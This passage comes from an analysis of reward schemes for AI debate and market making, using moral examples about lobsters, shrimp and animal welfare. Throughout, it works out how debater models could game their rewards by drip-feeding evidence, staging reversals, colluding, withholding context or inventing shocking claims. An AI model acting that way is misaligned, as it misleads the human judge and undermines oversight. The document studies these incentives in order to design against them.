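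Shah also doubts that market making can handle problems as large as ordinary debate can. If the judge can only check the sum of two numbers, debaters can still settle the sum of $N$ numbers by repeatedly splitting the list and arguing about the half they disagree on. A thousand numbers need only about ten rounds. In market making, the judge has to reach the answer from the arguments shown, which would take about as many arguments as there are numbers. Hubinger responds that $Adv$ could cite $M$'s own predictions for the two halves. Shah objects that the judge would then be trusting answers it can't check, and that these could support each other in a circle. For example, the judge could accept that 8 − 5 = 2 because 2 + 5 = 8, and that 2 + 5 = 8 because 8 − 5 = 2. Citing only shorter lists avoids circles with sums, but it is much less clear what the simpler cases of a moral question would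 be.

### Drip-feeding

The best-known objection to paying for changes of mind is that an expert who plans ahead can earn more by splitting information into ever smaller pieces and releasing them slowly. According to Hubinger, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, considered Grace's scheme and eventually gave up on it for this reason.

If the reward is the absolute shift in the judge's credence, an expert can earn more by splitting the evidence into pieces that point in different directions. Splitting doesn't help when every piece points the same way, since moving a judge from 0.5 to 0.9 earns 0.4 whether it takes one step or ten. But evidence seldom points only one way, and a Bayesian judge can't expect the next piece to push it in a particular direction. Suppose the full evidence would settle a question on which the judge starts at 0.5. Released all at once, it moves the judge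 by 0.5. If the expert can divide it so that each piece moves the judge up or down by 0.05, the judge's credence takes an average of 100 pieces to reach 0 or 1. The expert then earns an average of 100 × 0.05 = 5, ten times as much for the same information. Halving the size of the pieces doubles the reward.

Hubinger's solution is to make $Adv$ *myopic*, meaning that it optimizes only its reward for the current step. A myopic $Adv$ should immediately reveal everything that pushes $M$ in its chosen direction, rather than saving some for later. He considers this requirement more of an advantage than a drawback, because other safety proposals also need models that don't plan too far ahead, and he thinks it is easier to detect whether a model plans across several steps at all than to measure how far ahead it plans. To enforce myopia, he would have a person, assisted by $M$, estimate the probability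 that each model is planning beyond the current step, and add that estimate to the model's loss.

Shah isn't convinced that training would produce the behaviour Hubinger wants. Suppose the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads. $M$ and $Adv$ can see them all. The judge can look at only one coin at a time, doesn't have time to see them all, and counts each unseen coin as half a head. If $Adv$ reveals one random coin in each step, the judge's count changes by half a head each time, and $M$'s prediction changes by nearly the same amount. $Adv$ therefore gets a reward of about 0.5 in every step. If $M$ gave the true answer at the start and never changed it, $Adv$ would get no reward, so it has no incentive to help $M$ do this.

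Shah suspected that, if there were time to show all the coins, $Adv$ would learn to reveal a coin only some of the time and otherwise say nothing. $M$ could then never predict with certainty what the judge would see. Hubinger replied that this strategy isn't myopic. Shah answered that it is, because once $M$ has adapted to it, it gives $Adv$ a higher expected reward in each step.

Hubinger and Shah disagree about what a myopic model should hold fixed. Hubinger thinks $Adv$ should take $M$ as it is and choose the argument that moves it most. He doesn't count $Adv$ as myopic if it considers how its own habits will affect what $M$ learns. His reply to Shah works under that definition, because staying silent never moves the current $M$. But Shah is worried about what training would actually produce, which the definition doesn't settle. Hubinger concedes that ordinary training that looks only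 at the current step avoids encouraging the wrong sort of planning but doesn't rule it out. Ruling it out would take an extra constraint, and it isn't known whether the one he proposes would work.

### Three ways to measure a change of mind

How much a debater gains from drip-feeding depends on how the reward measures a change of mind. Hubinger uses two measures. The yes-or-no version of market making rewards the absolute shift in probability. The version for open-ended questions, where $M$ gives a probability to every possible answer, rewards the divergence of the new prediction from the old one. Realised entropy reduction is a third possible measure.

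The lobster judge starts with a credence of 0.9. One argument lowers it to 0.6, and a second raises it back to 0.9.

| Change in credence | Absolute shift | Realised entropy reduction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 0.300 | −0.502 bits | 0.449 bits |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.502 bits | 0.326 bits |
| Both together | 0.600 | 0 | 0.775 bits |

With realised entropy reduction, the debater's total reward is the judge's entropy at the start minus the entropy at the end, however many arguments the debater makes and in whatever order, because the changes in between cancel out. A debater therefore can't earn anything by changing the judge's mind and then changing it back. But the debater loses half a bit of reward for the first argument.

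The other two measures reward that first argument, and they also reward both moving the judge away from a belief and moving the judge back. Using divergence therefore doesn't stop debaters from earning reward through reversals. A single debater could stage them, and two debaters could share the reward from pushing the judge back and forth.

The major advantage of the always-positive rewards is that they preserve Grace's argument about where the process ends. Suppose a debater has one study suggesting that lobsters feel pain and another, equally strong, suggesting that they don't. The judge starts at 0.5, goes to 0.75 after the first study and would return to 0.5 after the second. Under realised entropy reduction, the debater gains 0.189 bits from the first study and would lose the same amount by revealing the second, so it has an incentive to withhold it. Under divergence, it gains 0.189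 bits from the first and another 0.208 from the second, so it has an incentive to reveal both, which leaves the judge at 0.5, as the evidence warrants.

### When a payment gives no reason to delay

Frankel and Kamenica studied which payments for information give the seller no reason to delay. They call a measure of information *valid* if it equals the benefit of the news for some decision. The benefit is how much better the decision-maker, given the new belief, expects to do by acting on it instead of the old one. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties. It must be zero for news that leaves beliefs unchanged, it must never be negative, and the expected total from two pieces of news must not depend on which comes first.

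Realised entropy reduction fails because it can be negative. Absolute shift fails the third property because its expected total depends on the order in which the judge hears things. The total is larger if the judge hears a hint and then the full answer than if the full answer comes first and the hint adds nothing. Frankel and Kamenica point out that any measure that behaves like an ordinary distance between beliefs fails in the same way.

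Divergence is valid, and the decision behind it is what probability to report when the payment is the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, much like the rule that trains $M$. Many other measures are also valid. For a judge who chooses between two actions and switches at a credence of 0.5, the valid measure is zero unless the judge crosses 0.5, and otherwise proportional to how far the new credence is from 0.5. Moving from 0.49 to 0.9 then counts for 0.4, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 counts for nothing. This measure would usefully correct Grace's scheme. Under her flat fee, an expert who nudges you from 0.49 to 0.51 and back earns two full fees, rather than the almost nothing they would earn under the corrected version.

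A measure of uncertainty, $H$, is valid if it equals what the decision-maker expects to lose by not knowing the truth. This is the case exactly when $H$ is zero for someone who is certain and is concave, like the dome shape of entropy. The two kinds of measure come in pairs. If they arise from the same decision, the expected reduction in uncertainty always equals the expected amount of information, as with entropy and divergence, and if they don't, this equality fails for some news. For a yes-or-no question where the judge moves from $q$ to $p$, and where $H$ is smooth, the matching measure of information is

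$$d(p,q) = H(q) - H(p) + H'(q)\,(p-q),$$

where $H'(q)$ is the slope of $H$ at the old credence. If $H$ is entropy, then $d$ is divergence. For the judge who moves from 0.9 to 0.6, the fall in entropy is −0.502 bits, and the slope at 0.9 is −3.170. The last term is therefore −3.170 × −0.3 = 0.951, which brings the total to 0.449. For a Bayesian judge, this extra term averages out to zero over everything the judge might learn. It changes what each result pays without changing the average.

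The theorem about delay uses a model in which a seller of information receives one piece of information in each of two periods. The seller can learn less in the first period and make up for it in the second, or learn something in the first period and hide it until the second, but must reveal everything by the end. In each period the buyer pays an amount that depends on the old and new beliefs. This amount is never negative, and it is zero if beliefs don't change. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the seller never has a reason to delay if and only if the payment is a valid measure of information. Even then, the seller is only indifferent about timing. Any scheme that gives a strict reason to hurry with some information must give a strict reason to delay other information.

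The "only" in this result depends on payments never being negative. Realised entropy reduction also gives this seller no reason to delay, because the total payment is the same whatever the timing. The model excludes it because it can be negative, and sellers don't usually pay buyers for bad news. A training process can easily give a debater a negative reward, so the theorem isn't a reason to reject entropy reduction for AI debaters. The better reason is that a debater can get more reward by stopping early, which the seller in the model can't do.

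The theorem also depends on whose expectation it uses. In the first period, the seller hasn't seen the second piece of information and has the same expectation as a buyer who has seen the first. Many debaters are in a different position. In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, for instance, both debaters could see the whole image before choosing any pixels.

Suppose a judge has credence 0.5 that boiling lobsters is wrong, and two independent studies each find signs of pain with probability 0.75 if boiling is wrong and 0.25 if it isn't. The first study found signs of pain, which would raise the judge's credence to 0.75. Given that result, the second study has a 0.625 probability of agreeing, which would raise the credence to 0.9, and a 0.375 probability of disagreeing, which would return it to 0.5. The debater can present the first study now and the second later, or present both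 together.

| Second study | How the debater presents them | Absolute shift | Realised entropy reduction | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Separately | 0.400 | 0.531 bits | 0.293 bits |
| Agrees | Together | 0.400 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Disagrees | Separately | 0.500 | 0 | 0.396 bits |
| Disagrees | Together | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not yet known (average) | Separately | 0.438 | 0.332 bits | 0.332 bits |
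| Not yet known (average) | Together | 0.250 | 0.332 bits | 0.332 bits |

If the debater hasn't seen the second study, its average reward under divergence is 0.332 bits whether it presents the studies together or separately, as the theorem requires. Under absolute shift, the reward is 75% higher for presenting them separately. If the debater already knows both results, though, divergence strongly rewards manipulating the timing. The debater earns more by saving up studies that agree and presenting them together, and by presenting conflicting studies one at a time so that the judge swings towards one answer and back again.

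So the theorem doesn't cover a debater who already knows the evidence, and divergence doesn't solve the drip-feeding problem for such a debater. The theorem also doesn't cover fabricated evidence, because the seller is paid only for information the buyer can verify. And it assumes that the buyer infers nothing from the seller's silence, but a sensible judge might wonder why a debater stopped after one study.

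These timing tricks may do less damage than lies or omissions, because the judge in the example ends up with the same credence whichever way the debater presents the two studies. They are more likely to mislead a human judge, who may remember changing sides better than the evidence, or may run out of time before hearing the correction.

### Market making with language models

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tested a version of market making on existing language models. In each trial, one model acted as both market maker and trader. As market maker, it answered a question with a claim, its reasoning and a probability. As trader, it saw that answer and wrote a one-sentence argument to raise or lower the probability as much as possible, having been told not to make up information. The market maker then answered again, taking the trader's earlier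 arguments into account. The trial ended after ten answers, or sooner if the last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other. Gho and colleagues compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and final answers.

The team tested 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families on five sets of questions. Two covered facts and common sense, and three covered morality: everyday dilemmas from online advice forums (Scruples), whether an action is wrong (ETHICS Commonsense), and fairness (ETHICS Justice). The average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows.

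| Questions | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Scruples | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| ETHICS Commonsense | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| ETHICS Justice | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Gains varied widely around these averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on the fairness questions, while the largest Qwen model gained less than half a point on them but 13 points on the advice-forum dilemmas. Of the 16 models, 13 improved on the dilemmas, 11 on the questions about wrong actions, and only nine on the fairness questions, seven of them from the Qwen family. Medium-sized models tended to gain most. Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models are too weak to use the arguments, and that the largest are already accurate and too confident to change their minds.

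These results are encouraging for the procedure but provide very little evidence about the reward. Nobody trained the trader, so it was never rewarded for moving the market maker. Nobody trained the market maker to predict a judge's final opinion either, and there was no separate judge. The comparison is also between a single answer and one the model had several chances to revise, so some of the gain might have come from the extra thinking alone. One could test this by asking the model to reconsider without showing it any arguments. Gho and colleagues report that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but also that debate sometimes produced larger improvements over its own starting point. They don't list debate's scores for each model, so it's hard to tell how general the advantage is.

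The stopping rule was also loose enough to count a market maker as settled if it output 0.42, 0.58 and 0.45, even though these values cross 0.5 twice.

Accuracy on the moral questions means agreement with previously collected human judgments. Some of the questions were very easy. One asked whether it was wrong to use dishwashing liquid to clean the dishes, and the market maker began with a probability of zero. A trader rewarded for moving that probability would have an incentive to invent something shocking about the liquid. Gho and colleagues assumed that both models would act in good faith and left the effect of deceptive traders for future work.

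## Paying for the value of information to a decision

Instead of paying debaters in bits, a trainer could pay for the *value of information*, meaning how much better the judge can expect a decision to turn out because of what he or she learned. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out the idea in a 1966 paper, "Information Value Theory". If $U(a)$ is how well action $a$ turns out, a contribution $c$ with possible results $y$ is worth

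$$\mathrm{VOI}(c) = \sum_y p(y \mid c)\,\max_a \mathrm{E}[U(a) \mid y, c] \;-\; \max_a \mathrm{E}[U(a)].$$

The sum is the expected value to the judge of choosing after learning the result, and the last term is the expected value of choosing now.

The earlier judge has credence 0.6 that eating farmed shrimp is wrong. Finding out whether shrimp feel pain would move that credence to 0.9 or 0.3, and finding out whether farms use forced labour would move it to 0.96 or 0.56. If the judge is a diner, giving up shrimp means a loss of 10 units of enjoyment, and eating it means a loss of 20 units if it is wrong, so the diner gives it up at any credence above 0.5. If the judge instead owns a shrimp restaurant, closing means a loss of 23 units, mostly from lost jobs, and staying open means a loss of 25 if eating shrimp is wrong, so the owner closes only at a credence above 0.92.

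| Crux | Expected information gain | Value to the diner | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do shrimp feel pain? | 0.296 bits | 2 units | 0 |
| Do farms use forced labour? | 0.056 bits | 0 | 0.1 units |

The diner has already decided to give up shrimp and would go back to eating it only on learning that shrimp feel no pain. That has a probability of 0.5 and would save 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 4 units. The owner would stay open whatever biologists discovered about pain, since even a credence of 0.9 that shrimp feel it doesn't justify closing. Evidence of forced labour, which has a probability of 0.1, would justify closing and save 0.96 × 25 − 23 = 1 unit. The crux about pain is therefore worth nothing to the owner, even though it has five times as many bits as the crux about forced labour.

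Frankel and Kamenica's theorem implies that the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits, is also the value of information for one particular decision. In that decision, the judge chooses what credence to report and is paid according to the logarithm of the credence reported for the correct answer. The disagreement is about whether to reward debaters as if every judge faced that decision.

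Researchers already use Howard's measure to decide when an AI agent should interrupt its user with a question. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents weigh the expected benefit of an answer against the effort of giving it. The usual alternative is to ask whenever the agent's confidence falls below some threshold, which ignores that a mistake matters more in a medical diagnosis than in a casual game. The agent in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) keeps several guesses about what the user wants, and a language model scores each possible action against each guess. The agent then values a question by the reward it expects from acting once it has the answer. Both methods rely on the user's task to supply the possible actions and a standard for scoring them, and a moral debate often has neither.

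### Before and after inspection

These calculations put a value on a crux before anyone knows the answer, but a debate judge usually hears a contribution before rating it. Selling information raises a related problem, which economists call the buyer's inspection paradox. Buyers can't tell what information is worth until they see it, and by then they have no reason to pay. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace where language-model agents read the information, decide whether to buy it, and forget it if they don't. Letting the agents inspect the information led to better outcomes.

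Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, argue that inspection isn't enough, because someone who has read a claim may still lack other relevant facts that the seller may know. In their example, a forecaster reports a probability for an event and receives a logarithmic score. The forecaster starts at 0.1, moves up to 0.4 after reading a persuasive claim, and drops to 0.2 after reading further context that weakens the claim. The seller knows both the claim and the context.

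The paper gives the seller's gain as log 0.4 − log 0.1, or 2 bits, for the claim alone and log 0.2 − log 0.1, or 1 bit, for the claim with its context. These are the gains if the event occurs. If it doesn't, the forecaster would have scored better by staying at 0.1. Averaging over both outcomes, weighted by the forecaster's credence after hearing the information, gives an expected gain of 0.449 bits for the claim alone and 0.064 bits for the claim with its context.

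| What the seller reveals | Forecaster's credence | Expected gain after inspection | Realised entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| The claim | 0.4 | 0.449 bits | −0.502 bits |
| The claim and the context | 0.2 | 0.064 bits | −0.253 bits |

A seller who is paid the information's value after inspection earns seven times as much by withholding the context. Paying for realised entropy reduction is even worse, because the seller earns the most by saying nothing.

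This matters because some researchers treat a rise in entropy as a sign of bad information. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026), which trains models to search for documents, argues for penalising searches that raise a model's uncertainty, on the grounds that they confuse the model or conflict with its reasoning. However, the reward it uses in training depends on the right answer. Without a right answer, penalising increases in uncertainty would bring back the incentive to agree with the judge.

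Valuing the information before inspection avoids this problem. In the probability table behind the example, the persuasive claim is available only one time in 16, and the context weakens it in a third of those cases and strengthens it in the rest. A seller who promises in advance to report whether the claim holds offers an expected 0.031 bits. Promising the context as well raises this to 0.035. Disclosing the context becomes unprofitable only once the seller knows that it will weaken the claim. But valuing information in advance helps only if the seller commits to disclosure before looking, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does. A debater who already knows the facts can't make that commitment.

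### Paying in hindsight

A buyer who is unsure what a piece of information is worth could buy advice about it, and then advice about that advice. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh show that the obvious way of doing this, in which the buyer uses advice only to choose what information to buy and then forgets it, can lead to a worse decision. For example, a buyer might be choosing between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers offer two facts, that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. Another seller, advising on which fact to buy, mentions that boiling removes the toxins. A buyer who forgets this after choosing between the facts will eat rice, whereas one who remembers it will boil the legumes.

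Their solution for markets is to let the buyer keep everything bought along the way and consider all earlier decisions when making each purchase. They prove that, before seeing the offers, a buyer would expect to do at least as well this way as with any other method that doesn't use offers the buyer hasn't paid for.

Training an AI model is different, because the model has to produce new information at some cost. For this case, they propose the *marginal value mechanism*. One instance of the model makes a contribution to help the judge with a decision. Another instance, which knows everything that the first one knows, can add to it, and so on until an instance expects to earn less by speaking than by staying silent. The judge records which action looked best after each contribution. At the end, the judge uses everything the instances have said to estimate how much each change of action was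 worth:

$$R^n = \mathrm{E}\big[\,U(a_n) - U(a_{n-1}) \mid \text{all contributions}\,\big] - \text{cost of contribution } n.$$

Here $a_n$ is the action that looked best after contribution $n$. In the forecasting example, if one instance makes the claim and another adds the context, the final credence is 0.2. Judged by that credence, moving from 0.1 to 0.4 was a mistake, so the first instance loses 0.068 bits and the second gains 0.132 bits for correcting it. The first instance would have earned 0.064 bits if it had also given the context, so it has a reason to do that.

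A divergence reward would also give 0.132 bits for the context, but the first instance would keep its 0.449 bits for the misleading claim. Scoring in hindsight removes that reward, along with any reward for pushing the judge one way and then back, because the rewards (before costs) add up to the value of the whole exchange as the judge sees it at the end.

The number of instances must be open-ended. If there were only two, they could agree to withhold the context and share 0.449 bits, because revealing it would leave them only 0.064 to share. A third instance could break this agreement by revealing the context and collecting the 0.132 bits. Training would also have to reward each instance for its own contribution, because rewarding the model for the total would teach the instances to withhold the context.

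Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also prove that if every instance correctly anticipates the others, the first makes a contribution that no later instance can profitably add to, and the others stay silent. If several contributions meet this condition, the first instance chooses the one with the highest value after inspection. This is like opening a debate with an argument that no reply can defeat. When information is free, the first instance gains by including whatever a later one would have added, because acting on some of the evidence can't look better, judged at the end, than acting on all of it.

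Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's result, the theorem assumes a Bayesian judge who shares the model's prior and knows how to interpret its statements. These are demanding assumptions for a person judging a model that may know much more than they do. The instances also have to recognise which additions would earn a reward, and if they all overlook the same context, none of them will supply it.

The effort of producing arguments causes a problem even if all the assumptions hold. In a moral version of another example in the paper, a cook is about to boil a lobster alive. With little effort, one debater could point out that lobsters tend their injuries, which would persuade the cook to spare it, and another could reply that this is only a reflex, which would change the cook's mind back. A long review of the evidence shows that the behaviour isn't a reflex, and all the evidence together favours sparing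 the lobster. Sparing it is worth 1 unit more than boiling it, but producing the review takes effort equivalent to 100 units.

The most useful statement is that lobsters tend their injuries. But no debater makes it, because one who says only this loses 1 unit after the short reply, and one who also supplies the review earns 1 − 100 = −99. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove, but haven't proved, that the loss from such omissions can't exceed the deduction for defending the right answer. In this example a limit of 100 wouldn't help, because the cook can lose only 1 unit. The problem could be common in ethics, where an unfamiliar view might take a book to defend but only a sentence to ridicule.

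The forum post *reinforcement learning from market feedback and other uses* describes the same approach as a general form of debate that also gives the human rater proper incentives. The 2026 paper comes with working software for an information market but no training results. Pallavi Sudhir's website lists reinforcement learning with this kind of feedback as current work.

### What a moral debate helps someone decide

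These rewards depend on the judge having a decision to make, but someone judging whether it is wrong to boil a lobster alive may never have to decide whether to cook one. The trainer could make reporting a credence the decision and score the report logarithmically, but then the reward is measured in bits again. Otherwise, the trainer has to specify the judge's options and how much is at stake.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) define moral information as anything that should change a person's credence in some fundamental moral proposition, including arguments, experiences and intuitions. They value it the same way Howard values factual information.

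In one of their examples, the leader of a foundation has $10 million for either malaria prevention or campaigns to free laying hens from cages. The malaria grant would provide 100,000 QALYs (years of life in good health). The campaigns would improve a year of life for 380 million hens. She has a credence of 0.99 that this is worth nothing and 0.01 that each improved year is worth a hundredth of a QALY, which would make the campaigns worth 3.8 million QALYs. The campaigns' expected value is therefore 38,000 QALYs, so she funds malaria prevention.

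She is already nearly certain, so learning which view is right would remove only 0.081 bits of uncertainty. But there is a 1% chance it would redirect her grant and gain 3.7 million QALYs, so the answer is worth 37,000 QALYs. At $100 per QALY, she should be willing to pay $3.7 million for it. MacAskill and colleagues then suppose that she can only find out which view the philosophical literature supports, and that she thinks the literature is right 90%, 75% or 70% of the time.

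| Reliability of the answer | Expected information gain | Credence if the answer favours hens | Value to the foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.081 bits | 1.000 | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 0.025 bits | 0.083 | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 0.008 bits | 0.029 | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 0.005 bits | 0.023 | nothing |

She would need a credence of at least 0.026 to fund the campaigns. At 70% reliability, even a favourable answer would leave her credence below that, so the answer has no value for her decision even though she learns something from it.

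This makes it hard to reward contributions one at a time. Suppose she can consult two sources, each 70% reliable, with independent errors. Either one alone is worth nothing. But if both favour the hens, her credence rises to 0.052 and she changes the grant, so the pair is worth about $920,000. The first source she consults earns nothing, and the second earns the full amount. The hindsight mechanism has the same effect because it only rewards contributions that change the preferred action. A debater building a case in several steps would be rewarded only for the step that changed the decision. Expected information gain rewards both sources, which is an advantage when good arguments are long.

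The value also depends on which options the trainer includes. Some philosophers have argued that people who are unsure about the moral status of animals should eat vegetarian food, because no moral view forbids it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the choice is rarely that simple, because buying beef from cattle with good lives leads farmers to raise more of them, and on some views it is wrong not to create extra happy lives. A person could also eat whatever is cheapest and donate the savings to the global poor. An argument about the value of creating happy lives might therefore be worthless when the options are tofu and factory-farmed chicken, but decisive when pasture-raised beef is added.

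### Comparing stakes across moral theories

In the foundation example, both moral views put the same value on a QALY. Without a common unit like this, nobody can compare how much is at stake on each view. There may be more than one reasonable unit.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate this with Harry, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. On what they call Ordinary Morality, human welfare matters 10,000 times as much as animal welfare, while on a rival view the two matter equally. One can move from Ordinary Morality to equal weights by raising the value of animal welfare or by lowering the value of human welfare. The numbers below include the pleasure Harry gets from his meal.

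| Harry's choice | Ordinary Morality | Equality, animals raised | Equality, humans lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

The two versions of equality differ only by a factor of 10,000, so someone certain of one would make the same choices as someone certain of the other. The difference matters only to someone who is unsure whether to accept equality at all.

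Suppose Harry has credence 0.1 in equality. Telling him the right answer removes 0.469 bits of uncertainty whichever version of equality he has in mind. If his version raises animals to the level of humans, he currently avoids chicken, and the answer is worth 0.9 × (99 − 10) = 80.1 units because it might free him to eat it. If his version lowers humans to the level of animals, he currently eats chicken, and the answer is worth 0.1 × 0.991 = 0.099 units, about 800 times less. The choice of scale also determines which side's arguments could change his behaviour, since he would have to be persuaded against equality in the first case and for it in the second.

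MacAskill and colleagues regard both versions as legitimate theories and leave the question of how much credence each deserves to moral argument. If Harry gives some credence to both, the version with higher stakes will tend to determine his decision. A credence of only 0.01 in the high-stakes version, with the rest in Ordinary Morality, is enough to stop him eating chicken. MacAskill and colleagues find this somewhat plausible, but worry about fanaticism when the credence is very small. A debater rewarded for the value of information would have a reason to exploit this by persuading the judge that some unlikely theory has enormous stakes. It would be hard to penalise this without also penalising debaters who point out stakes that really are enormous.

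When the stakes of different theories can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues recommend rescaling each theory so that the values it gives to the options have the same variance. This stops a theory from dominating because of its units, but it also treats every theory as if it had the same amount at stake.

Training would also combine rewards from debates about many decisions, which raises a similar problem even for a judge with settled moral views. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter. Another measure is the most the decision-maker should pay for the information.

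Uncertainty about how to treat risk can make moral information look harmful. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 units or give it up for a coin toss that wins her a mug worth 96. She is equally unsure between two theories of rational choice. The gamble is worth 48 under ordinary expected utility and 24 under a risk-averse theory. If she averages the theories, the gamble scores 36 and she takes it. Then an oracle offers to tell her which theory is correct, so that she can follow it. Consulting the oracle is worth 40 under expected utility and 22 under the risk-averse theory. The average is 31, which is 5 less than the gamble's 36, so by Rita's own standards learning the correct theory is worth −5 units.

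This happens because each theory also evaluates what Rita would do if the other theory turned out to be correct. Russell considers a rule that counts each theory's evaluation only for the cases where that theory is correct. Under this rule, consulting the oracle scores 40, more than gambling. But Russell proves that a judge can't always value both factual information and information about which theory is correct, unless the judge rules out risk aversion altogether. In one example, a man would turn down a gamble, but he knows he would accept it after seeing a coin land, whichever way it landed. He would therefore rather not look. A reward for the value of information would penalise a debater who told him how the coin landed. Expected information gain wouldn't, because it depends only on what he believes and not on how he chooses.

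## The case for keeping a winner

Suppose a judge has credence 0.9 that boiling lobsters alive is wrong. Alice, who defends boiling, says that the studies of lobster pain are worthless, and the judge's credence falls to 0.5. Bob shows that Alice has misdescribed the studies, and the judge's credence returns to 0.9. In an ordinary contest, Alice ends up gaining nothing from her claim. Bob had a strong reason to look for the flaw, because whatever Alice gained reduced his reward by the same amount.

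If the trainer instead rewarded each debater for informing the judge, as measured by divergence, Alice would receive 0.737 bits and Bob 0.531. Together they would receive 1.268 bits, even though the judge's final beliefs would be the same as their initial ones. Bob would still correct Alice, but he would have no reason to want her to argue better, since her bad argument gave him something to correct. A single model playing both roles could learn to make errors in one role so that it could correct them in the other.

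Zero-sum rewards rule out collusion between the debaters, because nothing they do can raise both rewards at once. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may settle into "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". A contest is also easier for the judge, who only has to choose a side.

A contest can still use the judge's credences. The trainer could reward Alice for any fall in credence between the start and end of the debate, and Bob for any rise. The game would still be zero-sum, and releasing information gradually would earn no extra reward because only the final credence counts.

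The argument assumes that debaters can find each other's errors. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, more skilled debaters should lead to more accurate verdicts if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them.

### Repairing a shared reward

Several methods can stop debaters from gaining by reversals. The table shows the rewards each would give for the lobster exchange, and how much more Bob would get by replying than by saying nothing.

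| Reward | Alice | Bob | Bob's gain from replying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence, paid to each debater | 0.737 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Net divergence over the whole debate, split equally | 0 | 0 | −0.368 bits |
| Own divergence minus the opponent's | 0.206 bits | −0.206 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Each change scored by the judge's final credence | −0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Contest: change in credence towards own side | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

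Rewarding only net change removes the gain from reversals but creates a worse problem. If Bob says nothing, the judge stays at 0.5 and the debaters split 0.737 bits. If he replies, they both get nothing. The debaters therefore do best by leaving a misleading argument unanswered.

Rewarding each debater relative to the other gives Bob a reason to reply. But Alice still gains 0.206 bits for raising a doubt that Bob fully dispels, because unsettling this judge produces a larger divergence than restoring the judge's confidence. If the judge had started at 0.5 and Alice had raised the credence to 0.9 before Bob brought it back, she would have lost 0.206 bits. So this rule encourages debaters to cast doubt on whatever the judge already believes, even when the doubt is baseless.

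Adding more critics doesn't help by itself. Under plain divergence, a third debater could push the judge back down to 0.5 and collect another 0.737 bits. A later critic helps only if they can take away earlier debaters' rewards. The hindsight scoring that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed to discourage withholding context allows this. If Bob kept quiet, a third debater could make his point and take the 0.531 bits from Alice. Hindsight scoring is probably the best of the repairs, but it needs the judge's credence after every contribution and an open-ended supply of critics, whereas a contest gives Bob a similar incentive with one verdict.

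### When winning favours the truth

Even when the debaters have opposed interests, the wrong side can win. Kovařík and Carey study how this happens using a simple model called *feature debate*. The world is a long list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the question asks for the value of some function $f$ of these features, also between 0 and 1. Both debaters know every feature. They choose answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ at the same time, then take turns revealing features until each has revealed $N$. The judge starts with an accurate prior, follows Bayes' rule and ends with an estimate $\hat f$. The first debater's reward is

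$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|,$$

and the second debater's is the negative of this. If the debaters answer 0.9 and 0.2 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The model leaves out lying, on the grounds that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it.

If the answer depends on at most $N$ features, the debate reaches the true answer, because either debater can reveal all of them alone. With $N+1$ relevant features, the error averages 0.5 on some questions and can reach the maximum of 1 on others.

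Some difficult questions require a longer argument for one side than for the other. Suppose a shrimp farm is acceptable only if it meets ten conditions, and it meets them all. An honest debater with nine turns can't show this, and the opponent only has to avoid mentioning the tenth condition. If the judge thinks the farm is as likely as not to meet each condition, the judge's credence that the farm is acceptable ends at 0.5.

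Stalling is another danger. A dishonest debater can reveal an unlikely problem that has an equally unlikely solution. The judge's estimate then drops sharply, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the solution. In a worse version, each problem takes several turns to explain away, and the judge runs out of patience before the honest debater finishes.

The judge's credence can also swing back and forth. Suppose the answer is "yes" if an odd number of ten features equal 1 and "no" otherwise. The judge thinks each feature has only a 1% chance of being 1, but all ten are. The judge's credence in "yes" starts at 0.09, jumps to 0.92 after the first feature is revealed and drops to 0.07 after the second. In a contest, this gives the last debater to speak an advantage. But a reward for divergence would be worse, since these two revelations alone would earn 5.7 bits on a yes-or-no question.

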